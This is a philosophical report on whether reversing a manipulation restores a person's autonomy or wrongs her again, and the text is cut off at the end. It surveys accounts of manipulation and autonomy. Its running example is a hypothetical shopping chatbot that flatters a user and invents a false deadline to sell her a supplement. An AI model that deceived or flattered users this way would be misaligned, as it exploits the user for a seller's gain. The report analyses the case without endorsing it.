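# Whether neutralizing a prior manipulation restores a person's autonomy or violates it again

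## What does it mean to neutralize a manipulation?

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Philosophers have mostly asked what it is and why it is wrong. Once a manipulation has worked, someone else can often reverse its effect on the victim, and the easiest way may be another influence of the same kind, such as a counter-advertisement or a well-timed scare. This raises the further question of whether the second influence restores the autonomy the manipulator took or wrongs the victim again by bypassing their reason.

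This report uses one example throughout. Mara asks a shopping chatbot whether a certain dietary supplement works. At first she puts the chance at 30%. She doesn't know that the company behind the chatbot earns a commission on every sale. The chatbot praises her for being so well informed about her health and tells her, falsely, that the offer ends tonight. By the end of the conversation she puts the chance at 70%, though she has learned nothing about the supplement. Neutralizing the manipulation means canceling its effect on her beliefs, desires or choices, by any method. A friend, or an AI assistant that works for Mara, could now try to do this by bringing her confidence back down.

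### Manipulation, reason and autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives everyday examples of manipulation, such as charm, guilt trips, exaggeration, nagging, and making someone doubt her own judgment. Rational persuasion instead offers reasons, as the chatbot would have done by showing Mara a good trial of the supplement. Coercion uses threats, as the company would have done by refusing to refund an earlier order unless she bought. Philosophers disagree about what unites the remaining influences. Some say they bypass reason, and others say they are forms of trickery or pressure. Flattery combined with a false deadline has elements of all three.

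Jongepier and Klenk (2022) report in *Online manipulation* that most accounts of manipulation require a manipulator who can form intentions. If a chatbot cannot form intentions, it is at most a tool of the people behind it. This makes little difference in Mara's case, because people at the company chose the sales incentive. Perhaps none of them intended the flattery, and the system arrived at it because it increased sales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser standard for such cases, which counts the influence as manipulation if the designers took too little care to avoid manipulative methods.

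Writers often describe manipulation as bypassing reason. Taken literally, the phrase would cover only influences that produce behavior without any deliberation, as subliminal advertising does in the popular imagination. Hardly any everyday tactic would qualify, and neither would those used on Mara, who was thinking the whole time. Taken loosely, to cover any non-rational influence, the phrase would include a candidate dressing well for an interview. In a middle sense, which fits Mara better, someone bypasses her reason by changing what she believes or does without going through her weighing of reasons. A deadline and praise for her good sense moved her, though neither is evidence about a supplement. Massimo Renzo, whose account the encyclopedia discusses, instead thinks manipulators exploit a person's capacity to reason rather than bypass it.

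A person is autonomous when she shapes her life by her own values and choices. David Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024), borrows Joseph Raz's metaphor of the autonomous person as part-author of her life story and not merely its protagonist. Autonomy comes in degrees and applies to single decisions as well as whole lives. Writers differ on what it requires. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), understand it as people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. According to *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply that Michael Klenk co-wrote, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum require that a person be competent to consider her choices and act on them, and that she reflectively endorse her ends and reasons.

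Manipulation most directly affects the component of autonomy called independence, which T. M. Wilkinson explains in *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* as freedom from the control of other people. If Mara had reached 70% alone, by misreading a graph, she would be just as overconfident, but her independence would be intact because nobody had steered her. Since the chatbot steered her to 70%, she has lost some independence as well.

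### Ways to bring Mara back

Her friend or her assistant has roughly six options.

| Method | What it would look like | Does it engage her reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling her what the chatbot did | Her friend explains the commission, the flattery and the false deadline | Plainly yes |
| Giving correct information | Her friend shows her what trials of the supplement found | Plainly yes |
| Imposing a delay | Her assistant holds the order for three days | Indirectly: it gives her no reasons, only time to weigh them |
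| Setting an opposite bias against the first | Her assistant puts the worst reviews at the top and praises her skepticism | No |
| Frightening her off | Her friend tells her a horror story about a different pill | No, unless the fear fits the danger |
| Erasing the belief | A drug removes the added confidence (thought experiments only) | No |

Telling Mara about the flattery gives her a reason to discount the conversation, while the trial results give her evidence about the supplement itself. Enoch treats exposure as the model response to manipulative advertising. In his view, a government that fully respects its citizens reveals how the advertising manipulates them and explains how to avoid its effect.

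Even these methods don't work purely through their content, since somebody has to choose which facts to mention and how to phrase them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients more readily choose an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. Enoch imagines an employer who gives staff good reasons to save for retirement but does it in a deep voice, knowing that people trust deep voices. He concludes that the employer partly persuades and partly nudges them. Hausman and Welch concede, in the passages Collins quotes, that an honest argument may succeed because of a soft smile. They still see a huge difference in aim between offering facts and valid arguments and taking advantage of someone's inattention. That seems right, and it is enough to give "open correction" a usable meaning. The friend tells the truth, hides nothing about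 what she is doing, and relies on the content to persuade.

A delay is harder to classify. Hausman and Welch count cooling-off periods among the measures that counteract flaws in decision-making without pushing people toward any one option. If the assistant holds Mara's order for three days, the false deadline no longer pressures her, and she may still buy. But if she cannot lift the hold, she has a separate complaint that somebody else now decides when she may spend her money.

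The opposite bias introduces the idea of a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters behavior without removing options or changing incentives much. For example, a cafeteria might put the salad at eye level, or an employer might enroll everyone in a pension plan and let them opt out. A counter-nudge is a nudge meant to cancel another nudge or some other non-rational influence, such as advertising. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) points out that nudging people for their own good is odd because it corrects flaws in deliberation by relying on the same mechanisms that create them. A counter-nudge could use the vanity that the chatbot played on just as well to make Mara proud of her doubts. Whether every nudge deserves a "no" in the table is debatable. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer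 (2023) holds that nudging is compatible with reasoning well, and that the danger comes from designers who can rely on people to guide themselves toward the designers' ends.

California's health department once paid for an advertisement meant to frighten people off smoking. In it, glamorous men in evening dress light cigarettes as a beautiful woman approaches, but each cigarette wilts and she walks away. The voiceover links smoking to impotence. Wilkinson gives several reasons for calling the advertisement manipulative: it plays on a widespread male fear, it blurs the difference between smoking being a leading cause of impotence and impotence being a likely outcome of smoking, and the men are remarkably young. But appeals to fear do not always bypass reason. Graphic portrayals of what smoking does are not obviously manipulative, even for viewers who learn nothing new from them. If Mara's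 supplement damaged the liver, a vivid account of liver failure might simply be a good way to convey that fact.

Wilkinson also distinguishes two possible results of such a campaign. It might make smokers notice that there is another side to the story, or make them distrust everybody's messages, so that nobody manipulates them any longer. He calls this de-manipulation. Or smokers might quit because they are convinced that smoking is certain to make them impotent. In that case one manipulation has replaced another, which is substitution. Mara's friend could produce either result with the same horror story, and may not know in advance which it will be.

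Erasing the belief with a drug has none of the features that make the milder methods look harmless. A common defense of nudges is that they only replace existing influences on a choice with others of a similar kind. In *The Mere Substitution Defence of nudging works for neurointerventions too*, Douglas argues that if this defense justifies typical nudges, it also justifies a neurochemical intervention that seems intuitively wrong. So anyone who excuses the reordered reviews because Mara was under some influence anyway has to explain why the same excuse does not cover the drug.

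### Preventing and reversing

As described in the table, all six methods begin after Mara has reached 70%. Her assistant could instead have flagged the false deadline as soon as it appeared. She would then have stayed at 30%, and nobody would have had to change any of her beliefs. Discussions of counter-influence often fail to distinguish prevention from reversal. Enoch groups nudges that pre-empt other influences with nudges that defeat them. A single anti-smoking advertisement also reaches both teenagers who have never smoked and adults who started after years of tobacco marketing.

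The difference between prevention and reversal matters morally for two reasons. First, prevention can often act on the message, whereas reversal has to act on Mara. Second, once she has the belief, she starts to build on it. Within a week she may have ordered a year's supply of the supplement, recommended it to her sister and found her own arguments for it, so whoever removes the belief also disturbs things that are hers. Prevention can be wrong too. An assistant that scares Mara off all supplements in advance has bypassed her reason before the chatbot could, and one that edits what she reads without telling her controls her in another way. But only someone reversing a manipulation can sensibly claim to be giving something back, because Mara has lost nothing until the manipulation succeeds.

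### The restoration view and the second-wrong view

On the restoration view, influence that returns a person to the beliefs they would have held without manipulation is not itself wrongful. The chatbot, rather than Mara's own reasoning, raised her confidence from 30% to 70%, so whoever removes the increase takes nothing she has a claim to keep. If she were left alone, she would act on the judgment the company wanted her to have. And if manipulation is wrong because it puts one person under another's control, an influence that ends the control can hardly be wrong for that reason. Wilkinson similarly argues that de-manipulation is unobjectionable on grounds of autonomy, although he is concerned with whether people are free of control, not whether they return to an exact earlier belief. Enoch reads Hausman and Welch as holding that counter-nudges do not offend against autonomy. He disagrees,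 arguing that a counter-nudge may be justified but falls short of the full ideal when it was possible to expose the original nudge.

On the second-wrong view, every bypassing of a person's reason wrongs them, even one that undoes an earlier bypassing. The view rests on an idea of respect that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces from Kant through several recent philosophers. Thomas Hill finds in Kant the idea that one should try to reason with other people rather than influence them by nonrational techniques. Claudia Mills observes that a manipulator treats reasons as causal levers, so a bad reason works as well as a good one if it moves the target. Renzo extends the complaint to benevolent cases, arguing that someone who manipulates you toward a goal you already have still imposes an end on you, because they do not treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Mara's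 friend does the same if she uses whatever will get the number back to 30. The chatbot's earlier manipulation does not change how the friend is treating Mara, who did not forfeit her claim to be reasoned with when the chatbot ignored it. Wilkinson, after making his case for counter-manipulation, admits that he is drawn to this thought.

Defenders of the second-wrong view can still accept that the friend should sometimes intervene. They can call bypassing Mara's reasoning a pro tanto wrong, meaning a wrong that other considerations may outweigh. If she is about to swallow the supplement and it would react dangerously with her heart medicine, they can agree that the friend should frighten her by any means that works. They would add that an open method would have been better if one were available, and that the friend may owe Mara an explanation afterwards.

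Neither side objects to open correction. The friend does not wrong Mara by explaining the commission and showing her the trials, whether she then drops to 30%, drops to 10%, or thinks it over and stays at 70%. What she would have believed without the chatbot matters only when someone changes her belief by other means, because the restoration view then defends the change entirely by where she ends up. The dispute is therefore only about the opposite bias, the fright and the drug. Suppose the friend could bring Mara back to exactly 30% by either an honest talk or a flattering remark, with equal certainty and effort. On the second-wrong view, the friend has a moral reason to choose the talk, while on the restoration view, Mara has no complaint either way.

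## Does manipulation leave a person less autonomous afterwards?

The friend can restore Mara's autonomy only if she still lacks some of it when the friend arrives. It isn't enough that the company wronged her. Suppose a neighbor takes her car without asking and returns it undamaged before she wakes. He owes her an apology, but nobody can restore the car to her, because she already has it. The restoration view is therefore correct only if manipulation leaves the victim less autonomous even after the manipulator has gone, in a way that another influence could repair.

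The deficit is hardest to find once the victim has made the belief her own, as Mara has six months later. She takes the supplement every morning and still knows nothing about the commission or the false deadline. If someone asks, she says sincerely that she believes in the supplement and is glad to be a person who looks after her health.

### Whether she lost anything

Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation deprives people of their autonomy at all. In a 2005 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, she argues that our duty not to manipulate or deceive one another has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". A manipulator usually works by influencing a choice that the target still has to make. Mara, not the chatbot, ordered the supplement, and she thought about it first, so in Buss's view she kept her power to choose and therefore her autonomy. Buss also denies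 that an autonomous person would rationally refuse all such influence. People manipulate each other constantly, often harmlessly, and her main example is romantic love, which may even require some manipulation. By contrast, Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, think the most successful seductions may both exploit a weakness and deceive, and that each of these attacks a person's autonomy.

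The encyclopedia offers a reply on behalf of Buss's opponents. False beliefs may leave a person's values and reasoning intact, but they make her worse at achieving the ends she has chosen, which is plausibly a loss of some form of autonomy. Mara wants to be healthy. If the supplement does nothing, she will keep putting her money and hope into the wrong thing for as long as she believes in it.

This reply to Buss does identify a lasting loss, but not one that restoring Mara's earlier belief would reliably repair. She would suffer the same loss if she had misread a graph, and repairing it requires an accurate belief, which may be far from her original one. If the evidence supports 10%, returning her to 30% leaves her too hopeful. If the evidence supports 80%, returning her to 30% makes her worse at looking after her health than the chatbot left her. The reply therefore supports correcting Mara,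 and it supports restoring her earlier belief only when that belief was closer to the truth.

A loss of autonomy during the manipulation would also not show that the person is less autonomous afterwards. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. One could say that he undermines her autonomy for a moment but leaves her with more of it overall. If the immediate and overall effects can differ in this way, a manipulator might also interfere badly with someone's choice and leave her fully self-governing a few days later. A lasting deficit due to manipulation would have to lie in how Mara now relates to her belief or in how she came by it.

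### Present endorsement

Harry Frankfurt held that only a person's present relation to his motives matters. He was writing about freedom of the will, but writers on autonomy have adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Mele's *Manipulated Agents* (2019) quotes two passages in which Frankfurt states this view. In 1988 he wrote that a person becomes morally responsible for his actions to the extent that he identifies with the motives behind them, and that how the actions and the identification came about is irrelevant. In 2002 he gave three conditions: the person acts because he wants to, he is wholeheartedly behind the desire, and his desires and attitudes are well enough integrated with the rest of his psychology to be genuinely his. If these are met, "it really does not matter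 how he got that way".

Such accounts, which philosophers call structural, treat autonomy as a property that, like weight or shape, depends on a person's present state and not on their history. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a snapshot property.

Six months later, Mara is autonomous on Frankfurt's account. She takes the supplement because she wants to, she has no reservations, and the habit fits her other habits. A friend who frightens her out of it disturbs a person who is governing herself. On the evening of the sale, Mara might not have been autonomous. If she half suspected that the deadline was rushing her, she was at odds with her own motive, and a friend who stepped in that night may have had some lost autonomy to restore. Frankfurt's account therefore has the awkward implication that the more completely a manipulator succeeds, the less lost autonomy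 there is for anyone to restore.

Critics think this shows that Frankfurt left something out. *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (McKenna 2012) quotes the philosopher Robert Kane on B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. Its citizens can do whatever they want, because their community has conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. They are wholehearted about everything, and the community's founder calls it the freest place on earth. Kane replies that their wills are not their own, because other people created their purposes. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman 1991) raises a similar objection to theories based on harmony among a person's motives. A manipulator can also produce harmonious motives, even over an entire life.

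McKenna defends Frankfurt's side by recommending hard-line replies wherever possible. Someone who gives a hard-line reply accepts that the manipulated person meets the conditions for acting freely and concludes that she does act freely, however strange her history. McKenna concedes that this goes against a strong intuition when the manipulation is massive. The hard-line reply is fairly easy to accept in Mara's case, because few people would think that a woman who has contentedly taken a supplement for six months isn't acting freely.

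Frankfurt's account supports the second-wrong view less than it may seem to. If the friend's horror story leads Mara to doubt the supplement wholeheartedly, she is self-governing again, however she came to doubt it. On a structural account, neither the company nor the friend need have any lasting effect on her autonomy. Any complaint she has against either concerns how they treated her at the time.

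### How the attitude arose

Alfred Mele's best-known cases involve people with the same present values but different pasts. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who works extremely long hours because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of careful reflection, cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to work more. Psychologists identify the values behind Ann's work habits, and brainwashers install them in Beth and erase any values that compete with them. Beth wakes up eager to work and, on reflection, thoroughly approves of her eagerness. She now meets Frankfurt's conditions as well as Ann does. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not.

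*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes at length a later pair of cases with higher stakes. When Chuck was young, he enjoyed torturing animals but felt some reluctance, so he deliberately hardened himself. Today he kills a man without any reluctance. Sally was one of the gentlest people on Earth until a team of psychologists, working overnight, erased the values that would have stopped her from killing and implanted Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbor. The desire surprises her, but she examines it, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and acts on it. De Marco and Cyr expect many readers to hold Chuck morally responsible for his killing but not Sally for hers.

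Beth's case is a better guide to autonomy than Sally's, because horror at the murder and pity for the woman Sally used to be both affect reactions to Sally. But even Beth's case is ambiguous. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) says that her treatment appears to undermine her autonomy or to use her as a mere means. The dean used Beth as a means on the night of the brainwashing, even if she was fully autonomous the next morning. A rescuer would have something to restore only if the brainwashing also undermined her autonomy.

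Christman turned the historical idea into a test. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes the original version, on which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold:

- She did not resist the development of the desire when attending to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance did not, or would not, come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
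- Her self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman uses "minimal rationality" to mean, roughly, that a person's beliefs and desires contain no manifest inconsistencies. Beth fails Christman's test because she would have resisted if she had watched the brainwashers at work. Mara probably fails too, since she would have pulled back if she had noticed during the conversation that praise and a countdown were raising her confidence in a pill. Her six months of contentment do not change this, because the test concerns how the attitude developed. On this account, neutralizing the belief may free her.

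Christman wrote his 1991 test for desires and left open whether it covers beliefs. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he extended it to values, character traits and many other psychological states. He also admitted a difficulty, which is that someone might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques her old teacher used on her. Similarly, Mara might be furious with the company when she learns about the commission and still want her morning pill.

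By 2009 Christman had a different test, which Quante (2012) reproduces in *Autonomous by default*. The person must be able to form effective intentions based on an attitude and to reflect on it critically. It must also be true that she would not be alienated from the attitude if she reflected on it at length, without distortion, in varied circumstances and in light of the history that produced it. She is alienated if she feels and judges that the attitude cannot have a place in an acceptable story of her life, given her practical identity over time.

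Mara fails the 1991 test because she would have resisted the flattery, but she may pass the 2009 one, since she can be angry about the sale and still accept the supplement as part of her life. Quante objects that Christman wavers between ordinary alienation and a deep alienation that destroys a person's functional unity. If only deep alienation counts, hardly anyone loses autonomy over a supplement. In addition, the 2009 conditions apply to "basic organizing values and commitments". A belief about one pill is not among those, though Mara's view of herself as health-conscious might be.

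Both tests depend on how Mara would respond to the facts about her history, so the friend can get evidence by telling her those facts. Christman warns that this can fail, because conditioning may be so strong that the victim still identifies with the desire after learning its source. A little flattery and a false deadline are not that strong, so telling Mara should be a fairly good test. It would also be the open correction that neither side objects to.

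### The size of the loss

Beth and Sally lose a large part of their character overnight. McKenna calls this global manipulation and contrasts it with causing someone to acquire a particular belief or desire, which is all the chatbot did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers have explored whether ordinary manipulation has the same effect as global manipulation on a smaller scale.

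Another of Mele's cases, which De Marco and Cyr describe, suggests that some manipulation leaves a person almost unchanged. Carl has promised himself he'll give up snacks for six months, but he feels a few resistible urges to snack every day and sometimes gives in. A manipulator starts flashing subliminal snack messages at him, which add about one urge a day, and Carl gives in to about 5% of these added urges. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge came from the messages or arose in the normal way.

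Carl and Sally differ partly in how much they can do about the change. Mele calls a value unsheddable over a stretch of time if, very roughly, the person can neither get rid of it nor significantly weaken it in that time. At the opposite extreme, he imagines Mabel, who can instantly erase any values a manipulator gives her and replace them with ones that match those she lost. He suggests that if a being like Mabel is possible, she might be responsible for what she does however she came by her present values, since she could change them at any moment. Mara is between these extremes. She could shed her confidence in the supplement if she had a reason to look at it again, but the company has kept that reason from her. Her loss is real but fairly small, and consists largely in not knowing something her friend could tell her.

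### A belief with two bypassings in its history

Suppose, even so, that the historical accounts are right, and that Mara's 70% confidence is not fully her own because the chatbot bypassed her reason to produce it. Then there is a deficit in her autonomy for her friend to repair. But the friend also bypasses her reason, by telling her the horror story about a different pill, which lowers her confidence to 30%. If bypassing her reason makes a belief less her own, doing it again can hardly make the belief fully hers. So the accounts that imply she lost autonomy also seem to rule out restoring it this way.

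We can resolve this by asking what the friend does to the belief. Suppose someone has painted over a picture. A conservator could dissolve the later paint and uncover the original, or a copyist could paint an exact replica on top. Visitors would see the same image either way, but only the conservator would have given them back the original painter's work.

Mara had grounds for her 30%, perhaps disappointment with other remedies and a general doubt about miracle pills. The chatbot gave her no evidence against them. If the friend removes the effect of the praise and the deadline, these grounds can support her judgment again, and her earlier belief resumes. Removing that effect bypasses her reasoning, but she then believes what she does because of her own weighing of reasons. If fear holds her at 30% instead, her old grounds play no part, and she has only a copy of her earlier belief.

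If Mara's old belief had resumed, she would raise her estimate after a good new trial of the supplement, just as she would have before she met the chatbot. If fear were holding her estimate down, she might not raise it at all. Once the fear wore off, her estimate might drift back up to 70%, because nobody had undone what the chatbot did.

By this criterion, a drug that removed only the added confidence would be better than praising Mara for her skepticism, an uncomfortable result because praise looks much milder. The drug would let her old belief resume perfectly, while praise would leave her with two opposing biases that happened to average out to the right belief. Anyone who still finds the drug more disturbing must be objecting to how the friend treats Mara, since the belief she ends up with is her own. After six months, though, she may have forgotten her old grounds or stopped caring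 about them, and then even the drug may have nothing to restore.

Sally cannot resume her old values, because the psychologists erased those that competed with Chuck's. Her rescuers would have to install kind values in her. They could copy her own from a record, so that the content at least came from her, or they could copy those of another gentle person, which would repeat what the dean did to Beth. Mabel's case shows that copied values need not be foreign to the person who has them, since she makes the copy herself. Sally's rescuers would make hers without her help and against her present wishes.

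The result of Christman's 1991 test depends on whether Sally's kindness counts as resumed or copied. If it is resumed, it developed over her earlier life, and we can suppose she never resisted that development. If it is a copy, the rescuers' operation produced it, and the murderous Sally would have fought the operation if she had been awake. Christman discounts a lack of resistance that comes from inhibited reflection, but he has no matching rule for resistance that comes from implanted values. A historical account would need such a rule to allow for Sally's rescue.

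### Bypassing or the manipulator

The puzzle also assumes that manipulation compromises an attitude by bypassing the person's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain values. De Marco and Cyr compare this idea with the rival view that the attitude is compromised because the person was subject to another agent's will. They write about responsibility rather than autonomy, so their conclusions apply to autonomy only to the extent that the two coincide. On bypassing views, Sally is not blameworthy because her new values did not come through those capacities, whereas on manipulator-focused views the reason is that other people manipulated her. Two further cases distinguish these explanations.

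| Case | What happens | Does a bypassing view explain reduced responsibility? | Does a manipulator-focused view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | Psychologists replace her values overnight, and she kills | Yes | Yes |
| Natalie | A freak electromagnetic storm changes her as the psychologists changed Sally, and she kills | Yes | No |
| Ernie | A goddess designs the zygote he grows from so that he will perform a certain act 30 years later | No | Yes |

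On a manipulator-focused view, whether Mara's restored belief is autonomous depends on whether the friend now controls her. Robyn Repko Waller's version, as De Marco and Cyr present it, implies that the friend does to some extent. Waller holds that a person deserves less praise or blame for an action if someone else effectively intends it and intervenes to bring it about, unless the person deliberately got the other to intend it. So if the friend frightens Mara out of reordering, Mara deserves less credit for her restraint, unless she had asked the friend beforehand to stop her by any means. De Marco and Cyr object that Waller's conditions are too broad. The conditions also apply to a man who eats a candy bar because his friend suggests it, and they don't distinguish him from Ernie.

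Gideon Yaffe emphasizes continuing control. His manipulators track their victim and would steer her back if she strayed, which leaves her with fewer possible lives. A shopping app that sends Mara a new offer whenever she hesitates would fit this description, unlike a friend who tells one horror story and goes home. Yaffe's account would suit the restoration view well, since ending the control would end the deficit. But De Marco and Cyr point out that Sally seems no freer if the psychologists die right after the operation. If they are right, the damage is in her values and remains after the manipulator is gone.

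De Marco and Cyr also describe cases in which manipulation has results the manipulators never intended. In one, a second neighbor sees Sally disposing of George's body, and she kills him too. Her responsibility for that death seems as doubtful as for George's, though the psychologists neither planned nor foresaw it. Mara recommended the supplement to her sister, which the company may never have intended. On views that tie the taint closely to the manipulator's intention, her enthusiasm is not tainted, whereas on a bypassing view it can be, because it grew from a tainted belief. De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view has some counterintuitive result. They add that the cases favoring bypassing views include much more than natural accidents like Natalie's storm, though they do not claim that manipulator-focused views face more problems overall.

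Bypassing views are also the ones on which being bypassed twice looks worst. Suppose that on the night after the storm changes Natalie, before she has hurt anyone, another storm exactly reverses the change. She wakes up as gentle as before and spends the morning helping a neighbor. Her history now contains two bypassings, yet it would be odd to deny her credit for her kindness or attribute it to the storms. So the number of bypassings in a person's history cannot be what matters.

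De Marco and Cyr's rough statement of the bypassing view is compatible with this. It excuses a person for an action if bypassing has caused a "significant change" in the attitudes behind it, but they do not specify the baseline for that change. If the baseline is Mara's confidence just before the friend spoke, her confidence has changed by 40 points and the friend has tainted it again. If the baseline is her confidence when her own reasoning last determined it, there has been no change. Natalie's second storm supports the second baseline, and the restoration view depends on it. The friend must then know how confident Mara was at that point, and must be right that her own reasoning would not have changed her confidence since.

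## Is an influence that undoes manipulation itself manipulation?

Suppose the friend does know where Mara's own reasoning had left her, and brings her back to exactly 30%. Mara might still complain that two people have now manipulated her. Whether she is right depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about this so widely that the same remark can be manipulation on one account and good advice on another.

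On the evening of the sale, the friend sees the order on Mara's phone. She knows about the commission, the flattery and the false deadline. She also knows that Mara dreads looking gullible, and she thinks playing on this dread will change Mara's mind faster than an explanation would. So she mentions, truthfully, that everyone at her office laughed at a colleague who bought the same supplement. None of the people laughing knew anything about the supplement. Mara blushes and changes the subject, and by bedtime her confidence has dropped from 70% to 30%.

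### What counts as bypassing reason

The friend has changed Mara's belief without getting her to weigh reasons. If every influence of that kind is manipulation, the friend has manipulated Mara. But a strict reading of "bypassing reason" excludes even the chatbot's tactics, and a loose reading covers every non-rational influence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the loose reading would include asking someone to imagine being treated the way he is about to treat someone else.

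In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) takes the loose reading further. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a sneer. The listener works out which from the delivery, but no one can assess delivery as a reason. Cohen argues that if delivery bypasses reason, all language is manipulation. On this view, the friend would be manipulating even if she explained the commission, because she would have to explain it in some tone of voice.

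One could instead count fitting emotions as part of reason. Asking someone to imagine being the victim would then be harmless, because sympathy for a victim is fitting. But we would need to know which emotions are fitting, and that is close to the question we hoped to answer with the idea of bypassing reason.

Both readings cause trouble for the second-wrong view, which condemns every bypassing. On the strict reading, the view gives no grounds for objecting to what the company did, let alone what the friend did. On the loose reading, it condemns anyone who smiles at a clerk to get better service. A defender could reply that the smile wrongs the clerk only very slightly, but then the friend's remark may wrong Mara only very slightly too. The defender would do better to condemn a narrower class of influences, which requires a principle for telling them from the rest. Accounts of manipulation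 offer several, but the defender has to choose carefully, because some of them don't condemn an influence that corrects a manipulated belief.

### Faults and mistakes

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what she thinks she has reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting, or further away than it already is, since few people start at the ideal.

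On this account, whether an influence is manipulative doesn't depend on the technique. If you describe starving children vividly so that I feel as sad as their situation warrants, you are doing what Noggle calls "non-rational counselling". A psychologist who conditions a patient to want what the patient already believes she has reason to want is practicing therapy. So the friend doesn't seem to be manipulating Mara, because she has moved Mara's belief toward 30%, which she thinks is about right for someone who knows as little about the supplement as Mara does.

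But the friend has also influenced Mara's emotions. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. Jill's anxiety may be reasonable, but Jack manipulates her by making it prominent in a decision that has nothing to do with it. Mara's fear of looking gullible is similarly out of place, since what an office full of strangers would think of her has no bearing on whether the pills work. The friend has corrected one influence on Mara's decision by introducing another that is irrelevant to it.

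Noggle's definition mentions beliefs, desires or emotions, so on a literal reading, moving just one of them out of place is enough, and the friend manipulates Mara. In another formulation, which Cohen quotes, Noggle asks whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the target's "decision-making situation". That suggests judging the influence overall, in which case the friend could argue that a more accurate belief outweighs an evening's embarrassment. The literal reading seems better to me, because on the overall reading Jack could stop being a manipulator just by telling Jill enough useful things about his family in the same conversation.

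The friend has a better defense if the fear only cancels an emotion the chatbot produced. The chatbot's praise left Mara too pleased with her own judgment. If the friend's remark leaves her neither proud nor ashamed, then no lever is further from its ideal setting than before the friend spoke. Some embarrassment would be fitting, because a company has just fooled her. But Mara doesn't know that, and she fears the laughter instead. The friend could have made her embarrassed for the right reason by telling her about the commission.

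Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, accepts the core of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. She adds that the person must fall short of the ideals in ways that typically aren't in that person's self-interest, or are unlikely to be in the present context. Doing Mara a favor isn't enough to excuse the friend under this condition. Barnhill describes a stubborn heart patient who takes his medicine only because a nurse asks him flirtatiously. Taking it is good for him, but she still counts the case as manipulation, because what matters is how well people usually do when they respond in that way.

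It isn't obvious how well people do when they respond to a fear of looking gullible. Barnhill imagines an adviser who motivates a politician by playing on his malice toward a rival. She thinks the adviser manipulates him if the malice is hot and liable to carry him away, but not if it is cold and under his control. Mara's fear could likewise be a panic that makes her drop whatever other people mock, or a settled wariness that has saved her from many bad purchases. It looks more like panic, since she blushed and changed the subject.

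Jason Hanna's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, concerns non-rational influence that affects the target's deliberation "for the worse". Such an influence can still make the target's belief more accurate. If the embarrassment leads Mara to look up the trials, the friend has improved both her deliberation and her belief. But if Mara stops thinking about the supplement so that nobody will bring it up again, her deliberation is worse, even though her belief may be more accurate than it was that afternoon.

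Noggle's view has developed since 1996. On his 2025 Mistake Account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state, as before, or an akratic choice, which goes against the person's own better judgment. Noggle adds akratic choices to explain why nagging and peer pressure are manipulative even when they trick nobody. Suppose the friend's remark had left Mara's confidence at 70%, but she canceled the order because she couldn't face being laughed at, even though she thought her health mattered far more. The friend would have induced a mistake because Mara would be acting against her own judgment, even if the evidence favored canceling.

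In the original case Mara acts on what she believes, so the friend has induced a mistake only if her 30% estimate or the fear behind it is faulty. The estimate may be reasonable, but she holds it because of some laughter in an office. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that Noggle's ideals have to cover the process that produces an attitude as well as the attitude itself, and Massimo Renzo counts getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason as manipulation. If a belief is faulty when its basis is bad, Mara has exchanged one faulty belief for another. Removing a mistake isn't in itself manipulation on any of these accounts, but a friend who uses fear to remove one will often introduce another.

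### Who decides what is a fault

So far I have assumed the friend is right about the supplement. She may be wrong, and fault-based accounts disagree about whether that matters. Noggle judges an influence by what the influencer thinks is ideal for the other person. He wants acting manipulatively to resemble lying, since a liar says what he believes is false even if it turns out to be true. He also wants people to be able to tell when they are acting this way, since it makes little sense to forbid something they can't recognize in themselves. Hanna instead judges an influence by what is actually faulty.

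The table compares these standards only for Mara's belief about the supplement. In the first three rows, the friend lowers her confidence from 70% to 30%. In the last row, a salesperson's flattery raises it from 30% to 70%.

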